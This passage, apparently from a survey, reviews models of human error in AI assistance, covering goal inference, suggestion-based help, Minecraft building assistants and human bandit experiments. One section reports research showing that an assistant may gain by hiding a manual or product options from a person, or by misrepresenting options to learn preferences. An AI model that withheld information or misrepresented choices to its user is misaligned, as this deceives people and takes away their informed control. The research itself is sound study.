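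The algorithm reduced its uncertainty faster than the alternatives and produced better policies. One alternative, which chose the starting points where it could least predict the expert's actions, failed completely because it did not distinguish noise in the expert's choices from uncertainty about the rewards. It requested demonstrations only from a "jail" square that nobody can leave, where the expert acts at random because every action is equally useless.

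The simulated experts follow the Boltzmann formula that the algorithm assumes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with the wrong β. The theorems about β are of little help here, because the known rewards for the goal and the ordinary squares fix the scale. If β is too high, the algorithm can't compensate by shrinking all the rewards together, and can only fit the expert's mistakes by changing its estimates of the hazard rewards.

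## Assistants that act alongside a person in multi-step tasks

An assistant that works alongside a person has to act during the task, whereas an observer that infers rewards from demonstrations can wait until the person has finished. The assistant's actions also change the situations the person meets next. If it opens a door, the person may walk through and never reach the junction where their choice would have shown their destination.

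Counting choices also helps little. The lunch assistant saw the same menu hundreds of times, but someone crossing a building or putting up a house rarely faces exactly the same situation twice. The assistant has to combine evidence from situations it has seen only once each, which requires hypotheses about what the person is trying to achieve.

### Keeping a probability for each goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models assistance as a hidden-goal MDP. The person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns acting. The person's policy depends on both the goal and the state, and it doesn't have to be optimal.

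The assistant starts with a probability for each goal. When the person takes action a in state s, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new probability of goal g ∝ old probability of g × π(a | s, g)

Suppose a person is walking to either the kitchen or the garage, and the assistant is 90% sure that it's the kitchen. At the next junction, one door leads towards the kitchen and the other towards the garage. The person takes the garage door, which would be a mistake if they wanted the kitchen. The penalty for a wrong door is 1 at some junctions, for a short detour, and 10 at others, because the door locks behind them and they have to walk round the building. These penalties are the same for both goals.

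An epsilon-optimal human with ε = 0.1 picks the right door with probability 95% and the wrong one with probability 5%. The odds in favour of the kitchen therefore fall by a factor of 19, from 9 to 0.47, no matter how bad the mistake would be. For a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1, the odds fall by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 if the wrong door is worth 1 less than the right one, and by e^10 ≈ 22,000 if it is worth 10 less.

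| Probability of the kitchen after the person takes the garage door | Wrong door costs 1 | Wrong door costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant assumes epsilon-optimal, ε = 0.1 | 32% | 32% |
| Assistant assumes Boltzmann, β = 1 | 77% | 0.04% |

If the person actually slips 5% of the time at every junction but the assistant assumes the Boltzmann formula, a turn towards the garage at the high-stakes junction makes the assistant 99.96% sure that the person wants the garage. In about a third of such cases, the person wants the kitchen. They would then have to choose correctly at eight low-stakes junctions before the assistant favoured the kitchen again, and they may arrive before that happens. Under the epsilon-optimal assumption, one correct choice cancels one slip.

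The assistant can't do this calculation from noisy optimality alone. With two doors, noisy optimality guarantees the direction of the update, because people heading for the kitchen take the kitchen door more than half the time and people heading for the garage take it less than half the time. With three doors, even the direction isn't guaranteed. People heading for the kitchen might take its door 40% of the time and each of the others 30%, while people heading for the garage take the garage door 46% of the time, the kitchen door 45% and the third door 9%. Both groups are noisily optimal, yet seeing someone take the kitchen door makes it slightly more likely than before that they want the garage.

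Fern and colleagues' assistant starts with the Boltzmann formula and corrects it using the person's actual choices. It treats the formula's prediction as a certain number of past observations, and after each task it adds the choices the person made. If the prediction counts as ten observations, seeing the person make a serious mistake once raises the estimated probability of that mistake from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 11. The correction applies only to the same state and goal, so it helps most in small environments where people repeat their journeys.

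### Acting before the goal is clear

Finding the best policy for a hidden-goal MDP is computationally very hard, even when the outcome of every action is certain. Fern and colleagues therefore approximate it. The assistant calculates each action's value under every goal, assuming it will learn the goal right after acting, and averages these values, weighted by each goal's probability. When the goals are nearly equally likely, this method often leads the assistant to do nothing.

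In a test of the method, twelve graduate students walked to a resource such as wood or gold on a grid of 49 squares, with a door on each side of every square. The assistant tried to open the next door for them, and saved them a little over half of the door openings. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%. One that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the person always had to open the first door. The saving was still about half when people took indirect routes. Some people kept to a fixed route whatever the assistant did, which neither standard model describes, because both assume that errors are independent.

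*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares averaging over goals with picking one at random, in proportion to its probability, and treating it as certain. Averaging was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable, because it kept both reachable. But in a problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, averaging failed and picking at random sometimes helped. A similar problem arises when an assistant misreads a person's serious mistake, because averaging then gives almost no weight to the person's real goal.

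Fern and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simpler case, in which the assistant's help can never do harm and the person always accepts it if it suits their goal. At each step, the assistant offers the action that would suit the largest share of the goals still possible. If the person declines and does something else, this rules out at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most three unhelpful offers, because three halvings leave only one goal.

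This argument holds only if the person never takes an action that doesn't suit their goal. If they slip once, the assistant permanently rules out their real goal, just as an algorithm that assumes perfect optimality rejects the true reward after one mistake. The Bayesian update avoids this by giving every action some probability under every goal.

### When the best action depends on the assistant

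The goal update treats the person's policy as fixed, but what a person should do often depends on how the assistant will respond. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) illustrates this with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places one more block, then the assistant places the last. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

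A person who ignores the assistant always starts at the side for shape A, but is indifferent between the side and the top for shape B. If the assistant's initial probability for A is b, then after a block at the side it becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 20%, this is only 33%, so the assistant puts its block on top and spoils shape A. Starting on top wouldn't help the person, because shape A has no block there, so they can't get shape A whatever they do. Assuming a higher β doesn't help either, because the formula above already describes a person who makes no mistakes.

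People who want B can remedy this by starting on top, without losing any value. A block at the side then always means that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever people can signal every goal in this way without losing value, one round of such reasoning is enough for the person and the assistant to reach the best possible joint result.

The assistant's reading of a block at the side has to match the person's habits, though. If 20% of people want A, the average rewards (out of a possible 2) are:

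| | Assistant assumes the person ignores it | Assistant assumes the person is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the assistant | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person signals | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The assistant that expects signals does worst with a person who isn't sending any, because that person starts half of their B shapes at the side and the assistant mistakes each of these for an A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about this kind of sensitivity, but reply that such an assistant at least lets the person control the outcome. A person who knows the convention can build either shape, which the other assistant doesn't allow.

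In a shared task, the definition of noisy optimality has to specify the assistant's policy. Someone who wants B and starts at the side 60% of the time is noisily optimal when they ignore the assistant, because both starts are equally good. With an assistant that expects signals, starting on top is worth 2 and starting at the side is worth 0, so the same person usually picks the worse action. Researchers usually define the optimum as the pair of policies that together earn the highest expected reward. If the human policy is fixed, the assistant's best response is the policy that earns the most alongside it.

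### Suggestions that a person may reject

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, work out this best response for an assistant that can only make suggestions. In each state, the person follows the suggestion with probability α and otherwise acts on their own policy.

Their example has two steps. Going left at the start gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right gives +1 and left −1. An inexperienced person goes left at the start, earning 0.5, and would choose at random if they ever reached the second choice. The optimal policy for the task is to go right twice. If the assistant recommends this, the person's expected reward is

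(1 − α)/2 + α²

which is more than 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25 it is 0.44, so the person would be better off without the advice. The assistant persuades them to take the risky route but often can't persuade them to finish it correctly.

Dieckow and Murena solve this by changing the decision process. The assistant's suggestions become the actions, and the transition probabilities include the chance that the person rejects them:

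chance of next state = α × (chance if the person complies) + (1 − α) × (chance if the person follows their own policy)

Any standard planning method can then find the best advice. In the example, the assistant should recommend going left at the start whenever α is below one half.

They state, without including the proof, that a person with this assistant never does worse than alone, in any state, if the assistant knows the person's policy and chance of acceptance. The main idea is that the assistant can always suggest the action that would be best if the person carried on alone afterwards. A person who accepts the suggestion does at least as well as their own choice would on average, and a person who rejects it does what they would have done anyway. The result doesn't require the person to be noisily optimal.

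The guarantee requires knowing the person's whole policy, not just their most frequent action. Suppose the person in the example goes right 55% of the time at both choices, which makes them noisily optimal, and accepts 20% of suggestions. They earn 0.28 alone. Advice to go right twice raises this to 0.36, but advice to go left first and right second raises it to 0.40. Q* assumes that later choices will be optimal, but this person won't choose well reliably enough to make the risky route worthwhile. For someone who accepted most suggestions, going right twice would be the better advice.

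In practice, the assistant has to learn how the person behaves. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) had already treated the person's rewards and biases as unknown. Dieckow and Murena's assistant updates its probabilities for the person's policy and for α each time the person accepts or rejects a suggestion. In a simulated navigation task with strongly repellent areas, it did as well as an assistant that knew the true values when α was 0.3 or less, and significantly better than one that recommended the optimal policy for the task. Performance fell most when an assistant greatly overestimated α. All users in these experiments were simulated.

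### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* replaces the simple formula for human behaviour with a model learned from people's actions. Its task is to build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both the human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, and their shared reward rises by 1 for each correct change and falls by 1 for each wrong one. With ten types of block, there are over 20,000 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment.

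Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual training method for such tasks, failed. The network wasn't given the blueprint, so most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. The AssistanceZero algorithm instead uses a network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions. With a simulated human, the resulting assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

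The researchers compared eight models of the human to train an assistant that would work with real people. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, and an experienced player assisted in half of the sessions. Two models were networks trained only to earn reward, one with a bonus for randomness that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others imitated the recorded actions, and the last three combined imitation with planning. Cross entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's next actions, so lower is better. The table gives the two reward-based models and the best predictor from each of the other two types.

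| Model of the human | Cross entropy, people building alone | Share of the house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward plus randomness (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward with planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann model predicted people's actions very badly. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, it did worse than giving all 20,000 actions equal probability, which would score about 9.9. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building speed close to that of real people. Imitation models predicted better when they could use earlier actions, so people's choices depended on more than the current state of the house.

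These results are evidence against the usual formula as a description of how people build houses, but they provide little evidence about noisy optimality. Many blocks are equally good to place next, and people may prefer a particular order for reasons that the reward doesn't include. The same half-built house seldom recurs, so nobody can check whether people chose the best action more often than any other.

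For the final test, the researchers chose an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the model in the table's fourth row. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were, in random order, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that when someone corrected a mistake by removing one or two wrongly placed blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant would remove the others like them.

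### A reason to hide information

An assistant can also change what a person knows. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask whether an assistant that shares a person's goals can ever help them by giving them less information than it could. It never needs to do this if the person is rational and the assistant knows nothing that they don't. If the person makes Boltzmann errors, however, giving them less information can help.

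In one example, a person has to run a command with one of two flags and doesn't know which is better. The assistant can show them the full manual, which gives the exact value of each flag, or a short summary, which identifies the better flag but not its value. The better flag is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A person who reads the summary therefore expects the better flag to be worth 4.

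Both texts identify the right flag, but the Boltzmann formula makes errors depend on the perceived gap in value. With β = 1, the expected losses are

- summary: 4 / (1 + e^4) ≈ 0.07
- manual: ½ × [1 / (1 + e) + 7 / (1 + e^7)] ≈ 0.14

If the person learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters, they become careless. Learning that the choice matters a lot makes them more careful, but they were already choosing correctly 98% of the time. The assistant should therefore hide the manual.

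In this example, the incentive appears only when β is above about 0.77, so it is absent for the people who make the most errors. At β = 0.5, the loss is 0.48 with the summary and 0.29 with the manual, because the person makes many mistakes and benefits from knowing when a mistake would mean a loss of 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some situation in which the assistant should interfere.

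The incentive disappears if the error rate is constant. An epsilon-optimal human's expected reward is

(1 − ε) × value of the apparently best option + ε × average value of all options

More information can't lower the first term on average, since someone who knows more can still make the choice they would have made knowing less. It doesn't change the expected value of the second term. In the flag example, a person who errs 5% of the time earns an average of 3.8 with either text. An assistant would have a reason to prefer the summary only if something else favoured it, such as the time it takes to read the manual.

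The example's informal justification is that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation leaves this out by using the same β for both texts. If the manual raised a constant error rate from 5% to 10%, the person would earn 3.6 with it and 3.8 with the summary. The assistant would again have a reason to hide the manual, though a different one from the Boltzmann case. Noisy optimality allows both patterns of error, so an assistant that assumes nothing more can't tell whether hiding the manual would help.

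Hiding an option is different from hiding a fact about it. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice among five products in which the person never picked one that the assistant had hidden. When the person chose almost at random and the assistant had private information about two products, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as possible, which in effect made the choice for the person. Hiding products could also help an epsilon-optimal human, if their random picks fall only on the products they can see.

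Emmons and colleagues give two other reasons to interfere, neither of which depends on human error. An assistant might hide software versions that it knows are incompatible, because it has no other way to tell the person. It might also misrepresent the available options to see which the person prefers. Better communication removes both reasons.

### When the person follows a prescribed rule

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* specifies how the human should act instead of modelling human error. In each round, the human takes an action after seeing a preference that is hidden from the assistant. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both see a reward between 0 and 1. The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, one mapping preferences to human actions and the other mapping human actions to responses.

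Finding that pair is hard because even a game with ten possible preferences, five human actions and five responses has about 30 billion pairs. The paper's algorithms run in reasonable time and guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Leaving aside factors that depend on the size of the game, the shortfall is about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and about 0.03 per round after a million. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only roughly as the square root of T.

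The paper also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture about hard computational problems is false. A pair may still do much better in a particular game.

These guarantees require the human to run an algorithm too. In the version without a shared code, the human feeds all their past preferences into a procedure that plans for both sides, then plays the human half of the plan. The procedure rarely changes its plan, so the assistant has time to adapt to each new plan. The assistant can use any of a broad class of learning methods that cope with changing conditions.

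A program could follow this rule, but a person is unlikely to. Occasional slips would do limited damage, since each reduces the reward by at most 1 in its own round and the assistant's learning method doesn't assume that the human acts perfectly. By the logic of the paper's proof, independent slips at a rate of 5% would add at most about 500 to the shortfall over 10,000 rounds. However, that addition grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round would no longer go to zero. The proof doesn't cover someone who ignores the rule and picks whatever seems best at the time.

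## How people err in experiments

An assistant that copies a person's most common choice corrects their random slips but makes a fixed misconception permanent. Whether it helps therefore depends on how people err, especially on whether they choose the best option more often than any other. Four kinds of error have different effects.

| Error | Example | Is the best option still the commonest choice? |
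|---|---|---|
| Random lapse | Pressing the wrong button | Yes |
| Probability matching | Picking a 70% option 70% of the time | Yes |
| Exploration | Trying a dish to see what it is like | Sometimes, usually once the person has learned enough |
| Systematic bias | Avoiding a good option because it is risky | Not if the bias puts a worse option first |

If a person lapses with probability ε and then picks one of N options uniformly at random, they choose each option with probability (1 − ε)f + ε/N, where f is the probability that they would choose it without a lapse. Lapses bring the probabilities closer together but keep their order.

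Probability matching loses more reward than it seems to. Suppose a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right 30%, and a person has to guess the side. Someone who always guesses left is correct 70% of the time. Someone who matches probabilities guesses left only 70% of the time, and is correct 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Left is still their most common guess, so an assistant that follows the most-frequent-arm rule soon settles on left and recovers the full 12 percentage points.

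A systematic bias is compatible with noisy optimality unless it makes another option seem better than the best one. For example, a diner might value curry at 10 and soup at 9. If they overrate the soup by 0.5, they still prefer the curry, at 10 against 9.5. If they overrate it by 2, they usually order the soup.

### Bandit experiments with people

*Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (Zhang and Yu, 2013) analysed the choices of 451 people at the University of Amsterdam. Each person played 20 games with four arms and 15 rounds. Every pull gave a reward of 1 or 0, and each arm's reward probability stayed fixed throughout a game. The screen showed the record of every arm, so players didn't need to remember past results.

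Zhang and Yu tested two models of how players learn. In the fixed belief model, a player assumes each arm's chance of giving a reward never changes. In the dynamic belief model, the player thinks it might change at any round, so gives old results less weight. They combined these models with an optimal policy and two simpler choice rules, epsilon-greedy and knowledge gradient. They also tested win-stay-lose-shift, which needs no estimates.

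The knowledge gradient picks the arm with the highest value of

estimated chance of paying + (further rounds) × v

where v is how much one more pull of that arm should raise the best estimate. Suppose a familiar arm pays half the time and an untried arm could pay at any rate from 0 to 1. A success would raise the untried arm's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, while after a failure the player could return to the familiar arm, so v is half of 1/6, or 0.083. With ten further rounds the bonus is 0.83, and it shrinks to nothing by the end of the game.

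Zhang and Yu compared the models by the average probability each gave to people's actual choices in games not used for fitting. The knowledge gradient with dynamic beliefs did best. When they fitted parameters to each person separately, epsilon-greedy with dynamic beliefs came close. It matched people's choices better than the knowledge gradient did early in a game, but worse later.

The fitted players behaved as if the arms changed about every five rounds. They often left an arm that had just given a reward, which an optimal player would almost never do. An optimal player would also choose the arm with the best record more often as the game went on, but these players did not.

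If people discount experience like this outside the laboratory, one of the guarantees for assisting a learner fails. The exploration days in Chan and colleagues' second proposition help only if the person's average for each dish converges to its true value, and a forgetful person's estimate doesn't. By day 10,000 in the earlier example, about 200 days pass between exploratory curries, and the person no longer gives the last one any weight. If the soup is good 60% of the time and the curry 70%, they may ask for soup again after each good one, and the assistant may serve it on nearly every day between exploratory curries.

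Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, asked players what they expected from bandit arms they had not tried. The 107 students played 200 games of a bandit presented as ice fishing, with four holes and 15 attempts per game. The games were set on four lakes. On average, a hole yielded a fish on 67% of attempts in two lakes and 33% in the other two. Before they started, students read a description of each lake and saw sample catches from 20 places. After each game, 32 of them estimated the catch rate at any holes they had not tried.

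The estimates were too low in three of the four lakes, and did not differ significantly between lakes with plentiful and scarce fish. Underrating every hole equally wouldn't change which looked best, but experience corrects the estimates only for holes a person has tried. Suppose someone in a plentiful lake expects an untried hole to yield a fish 40% of the time, and their first hole yields one 55% of the time. Given that belief, they have good reason to stay, although the average untried hole would yield a fish 67% of the time. Their most common choice can then be a below-average hole, even if they never make a careless mistake.

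The students still earned only slightly less than an optimal player. Guo and Yu's simulations suggest that pessimism partly compensates for two other faults, noisy choice and the false belief that the holes keep changing. An assistant that corrected only the pessimism could therefore make a player do worse.

Their choice rule includes probability matching as a special case. A player picks each arm with a probability proportional to

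(estimated chance of paying)^b

where b = 1 is exact matching and a higher b means sharper choice. For the two learning models whose values they list, the fixed belief model and a simple reinforcement learner, the average fitted b ranged from about 5 to 12. If a player estimates one arm at 0.6 and three others at 0.5, matching gives the best-looking arm 29% of the choices, while b = 5 gives it 45%. It is the favourite in both cases.

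This rule is the Boltzmann formula applied to the logarithm of the estimate. The odds of choosing one arm over another therefore depend on the ratio of their estimates, and are the same for 0.8 against 0.4 as for 0.2 against 0.1. An assistant that applied the usual formula would infer that the two gaps in value are equal, although the first is four times the second.

### Softmax, lapses and mixtures of the two

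Psychologists usually call the Boltzmann formula "softmax" and apply it to the values a person has learned so far rather than to the true values. Several studies have fitted both softmax and models with lapses to the same choices, and the differences tend to be small.

In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) had 206 people play an online bandit task in which the chances of reward and punishment drifted over time. Adding a lapse rate to their learning model improved its predictions only marginally. Without lapses, the model's top prediction matched 59.6% of choices, compared with 33% for guessing. *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* tested the same mixture of softmax and random answers that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons. The mixture's predictive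 score was worse by 31, with a standard error of 43, so there was no good reason to prefer either model.

The choice of error model can matter more when a person plans ahead. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) uses epsilon-greedy choice in its main analysis and softmax as a check. Its simulated consumers account for their own future errors, so the assumed error pattern changes the value of an option today. A consumer who expects to choose at random later has less reason to gather information now.

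Errors may also cluster in time. *Dynamic noise estimation* finds that a model whose noise level changes over time fits choices better than one with constant noise. On one of its datasets, letting the noise vary also raised the estimated inverse temperature. A person who chooses carefully except during spells of inattention can look like someone who is slightly careless all the time. An assistant that counts choices would learn little from those made during such spells.

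*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) refits human bandit data with two additions to softmax, a bonus for uncertain arms and a bonus for repeating the last choice. The repetition bonus can make someone choose the better option more often overall, even though it makes them repeat mistakes. For example, if a person would otherwise order curry instead of soup 73% of the time, the bonus might add 2 to the log-odds of whatever they ordered yesterday. After ordering soup, the worse dish, they would order it again 73% of the time. But after ordering curry they would repeat it 95% of the time, so in the long run they would order curry on 85% of days, with their mistakes coming in runs.

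These fits are weak evidence for noisy optimality, because softmax, epsilon-greedy and the mixture all make the option with the highest estimated value the most probable choice. A good fit can't show that this option is actually the best. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* questions a more basic assumption, that people compare the values of all the options before choosing. Someone who keeps choosing an option until it disappoints them may never find out that another is better.

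A task in which the researcher knows the right answer gives a more direct test. In *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* (Shahdoust, Cowan and colleagues, 2026), 47 people saw a card numbered from 1 to 9 and guessed whether it was higher or lower than an opponent's hidden card. They won 50 cents if they were right and lost 50 cents if they were wrong. When all numbers were equally common, people were right 76.7% of the time. Always making the best guess would be right 77.8% of the time if the two cards never matched, so most of their guesses must have been the best available.

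People did worse when they had to take account of which deck was in use. With a deck in which low numbers were more common, the point at which they said "higher" half the time averaged 3.9 when they played only that deck for a whole block, and 4.4 when the decks alternated from trial to trial, each identified by a colour. On a 4, the typical player therefore leaned towards "lower" in the single-deck block and "higher" in the alternating one. The odds were the same in both blocks, so one of these preferences was wrong unless the two answers were equally good. Shahdoust and colleagues attribute the change to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common things are.

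They also compared learning models. Softmax came closest to the reward history of 10 people and epsilon-greedy to that of 5. For 31 people the best match was a model that learns at different rates from outcomes that are better and worse than expected. Unequal learning rates can break noisy optimality when some options vary more than others. Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A person's estimate settles around

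a₊p / [a₊p + a₋(1 − p)]

where a₊ and a₋ are the learning rates for good and bad surprises. Someone who learns twice as fast from bad surprises will estimate an arm that pays 55% of the time at about 0.38. They will then prefer an arm that always pays 0.5, and no amount of experience will correct the mistake.

### When risk aversion is a mistake

A person can also avoid risk because each additional unit of money is worth less to them than the last. Suppose one arm always pays 4 and another pays 10 or nothing with equal probability, for an average of 5. If the person values an amount by its square root, the safe arm is worth 2 to them and the risky arm is worth √10/2 ≈ 1.58. With β = 1, they choose the safe arm 60% of the time.

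An assistant that assumes participants choose by average payment will conclude that the safe arm pays more. As with the soup-lover, always giving them their most common choice then raises the loss in average payment from 0.6 to 1 per round.

The simulated human in Koller and colleagues' experiments values gains by their square root, weighs losses more heavily and misjudges probabilities. Their assistant corrects for this bias, but it did not significantly raise the reward in a bandit whose risky arm was better. In a bandit whose safe arm was better, the biased human earned 161.41 alone, significantly more than the 159.18 earned with the assistant or the 155.94 earned by an unbiased player. The bias presumably helped by making the human give up on the risky arm sooner. The assistant moved the results towards those of an unbiased player in both bandits, which lowered the reward in the second.

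Someone who picks the safe arm may dislike uncertainty and be happy to give up some average reward to avoid it. The safe arm is then the best one for them, and they are noisily optimal. Koller and colleagues exclude this possibility by defining their human as someone who wants only to maximise total reward but misperceives the averages, rather than someone who deliberately limits risk. An assistant watching a real person can't rule out a dislike of uncertainty, because it can lead to the same choices as misperceiving the averages.

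An assistant that guesses wrong about what the person wants harms them either way. If the square root describes what the person really wants, the gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 2.5, so an assistant that always gambles deprives them of the equivalent of 1.5 a round. If the person cares only about the average, an assistant that always plays safe loses them an average of 1 a round.

How the payments add up can help show whether avoiding the risky arm is an error or a preference. Over 100 rounds, the safe arm pays 400 and the risky arm pays 500 on average, with only about a 2% chance of less than 400. Someone who values their final total by its square root should prefer the risky arm, which has an expected value of about 22.3 on that scale, compared with 20 for the safe arm. So if the payments all go into one account, avoiding the risk every time is hard to defend as a preference.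 But if the payoffs are meals, a person can reasonably want each one to be reliable, because a good lunch on Tuesday doesn't make up for going hungry on Monday. Showing the person the likely totals and asking them to choose again would give better evidence than watching them make more of the same choices.

### Errors that a person repeats

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution starts from the observation that people tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. The usual models draw a new error at every step. Laidlaw and Dragan instead have each person draw a whole policy π at the start, with probability proportional to

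exp(β × expected total reward of π)

The person then keeps this policy, so their earlier actions help predict later ones. For the commuter who took the second-best of three routes four days in a row, the policy distribution gives a 73% chance of the same route on day five, while the usual model still predicts the best one.

Repeated errors defeat majority voting. Suppose a commuter has two routes and loses 1 a day on the worse one, with each day counting 0.9 times as much as the day before. Always taking the worse route loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. With β = 0.1, and only the two policies of always taking one route, the chance that the commuter settles on the worse one is

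1 / (1 + e^(0.1 × 10)) ≈ 27%.

If the commuter chose independently each day with a 27% chance of error, the probability that the better route had a majority after 51 days would be above 99.9%. If the commuter always takes the same route, the days after the first add no evidence about which route is better, so the majority is wrong 27% of the time however long the assistant watches.

The problem remains even if each person's choices are partly random. If a commuter can mix the routes in any proportion, and all proportions are equally likely before the weighting by reward, the share of people who take the worse route more often is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. A majority vote across people still identifies the better route, because most of them favour it. When an experiment pools its participants, the best option can therefore be the most common choice even though many individuals consistently prefer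 a worse one.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. The model must be given the reward, but it needs no recordings of people beforehand. A neural network takes a situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training makes these policies varied and high in reward. A second network, trained on 50,000 sampled policies, predicts a player's next action from their earlier ones.

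In all three kitchens, the model predicted people's actions nearly as well as a network trained to imitate recorded players. The usual Boltzmann model (the maximum causal entropy version, not the formula with Q*) did no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan also show a selected example from each kitchen in which a player returned to the same situation several times and most often took the same suboptimal action.

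The comparison is less one-sided in the appendix. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting inaction, and a model with no information about rewards did. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the usual Boltzmann model predicted better but remained behind the other two, and the policy distribution was slightly less accurate than imitation at predicting the exact action.

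Laidlaw and Dragan also trained assistants to play alongside each model of the human. They tested the assistants with a program that imitated recorded players, rather than a person. In all three kitchens, assistants trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the usual Boltzmann model. An assistant that could remember its partner's earlier actions did about as well as one that could not, although the model's main appeal is that it can adapt to a particular person. They suggest that assistants with memory may be hard to train.

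### The case for richer models

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that a useful model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using an assistant on a phone. People also get tired, lose interest and learn. The experiments support all three points, since different models fit different people in the card game, the same card produced different answers in different blocks, and noise varied over time.

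Some researchers add this variety by adjusting β. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, estimate a separate β for each player of an educational science game and treat it as a measure of ability. Players with a higher β earned more reward and completed more of the game. But they caution that in an earlier model of this type, differences in goals, strategy or understanding of the task could be mistaken for differences in β. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β vary between situations instead. In both models, the best action is still the most probable one as long as β is positive and the action values are right, so neither can describe someone who consistently prefers a worse option.

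Models that can describe such a person are harder to use. A model trained by imitation needs recordings from the same task and may not transfer to another. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder. They also find that neuroscience is often too detailed to help designers, and psychology too general. Attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

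The policy distribution avoids most of the need for human data by assuming a known reward. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that their model will also improve reward inference, because a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the reward when it isn't. But if a model allows for repeated errors, repeated choices are weaker evidence. Suppose an assistant has no initial view on which of the commuter's two routes is better, and sees the commuter take the same one four days in a row. If errors are independent and happen 27% of the time, the assistant should be 98% sure that this route is better. If the commuter instead chose a route once and kept to it, the assistant should be only 73% sure, and seeing the same choice on more days wouldn't change that.
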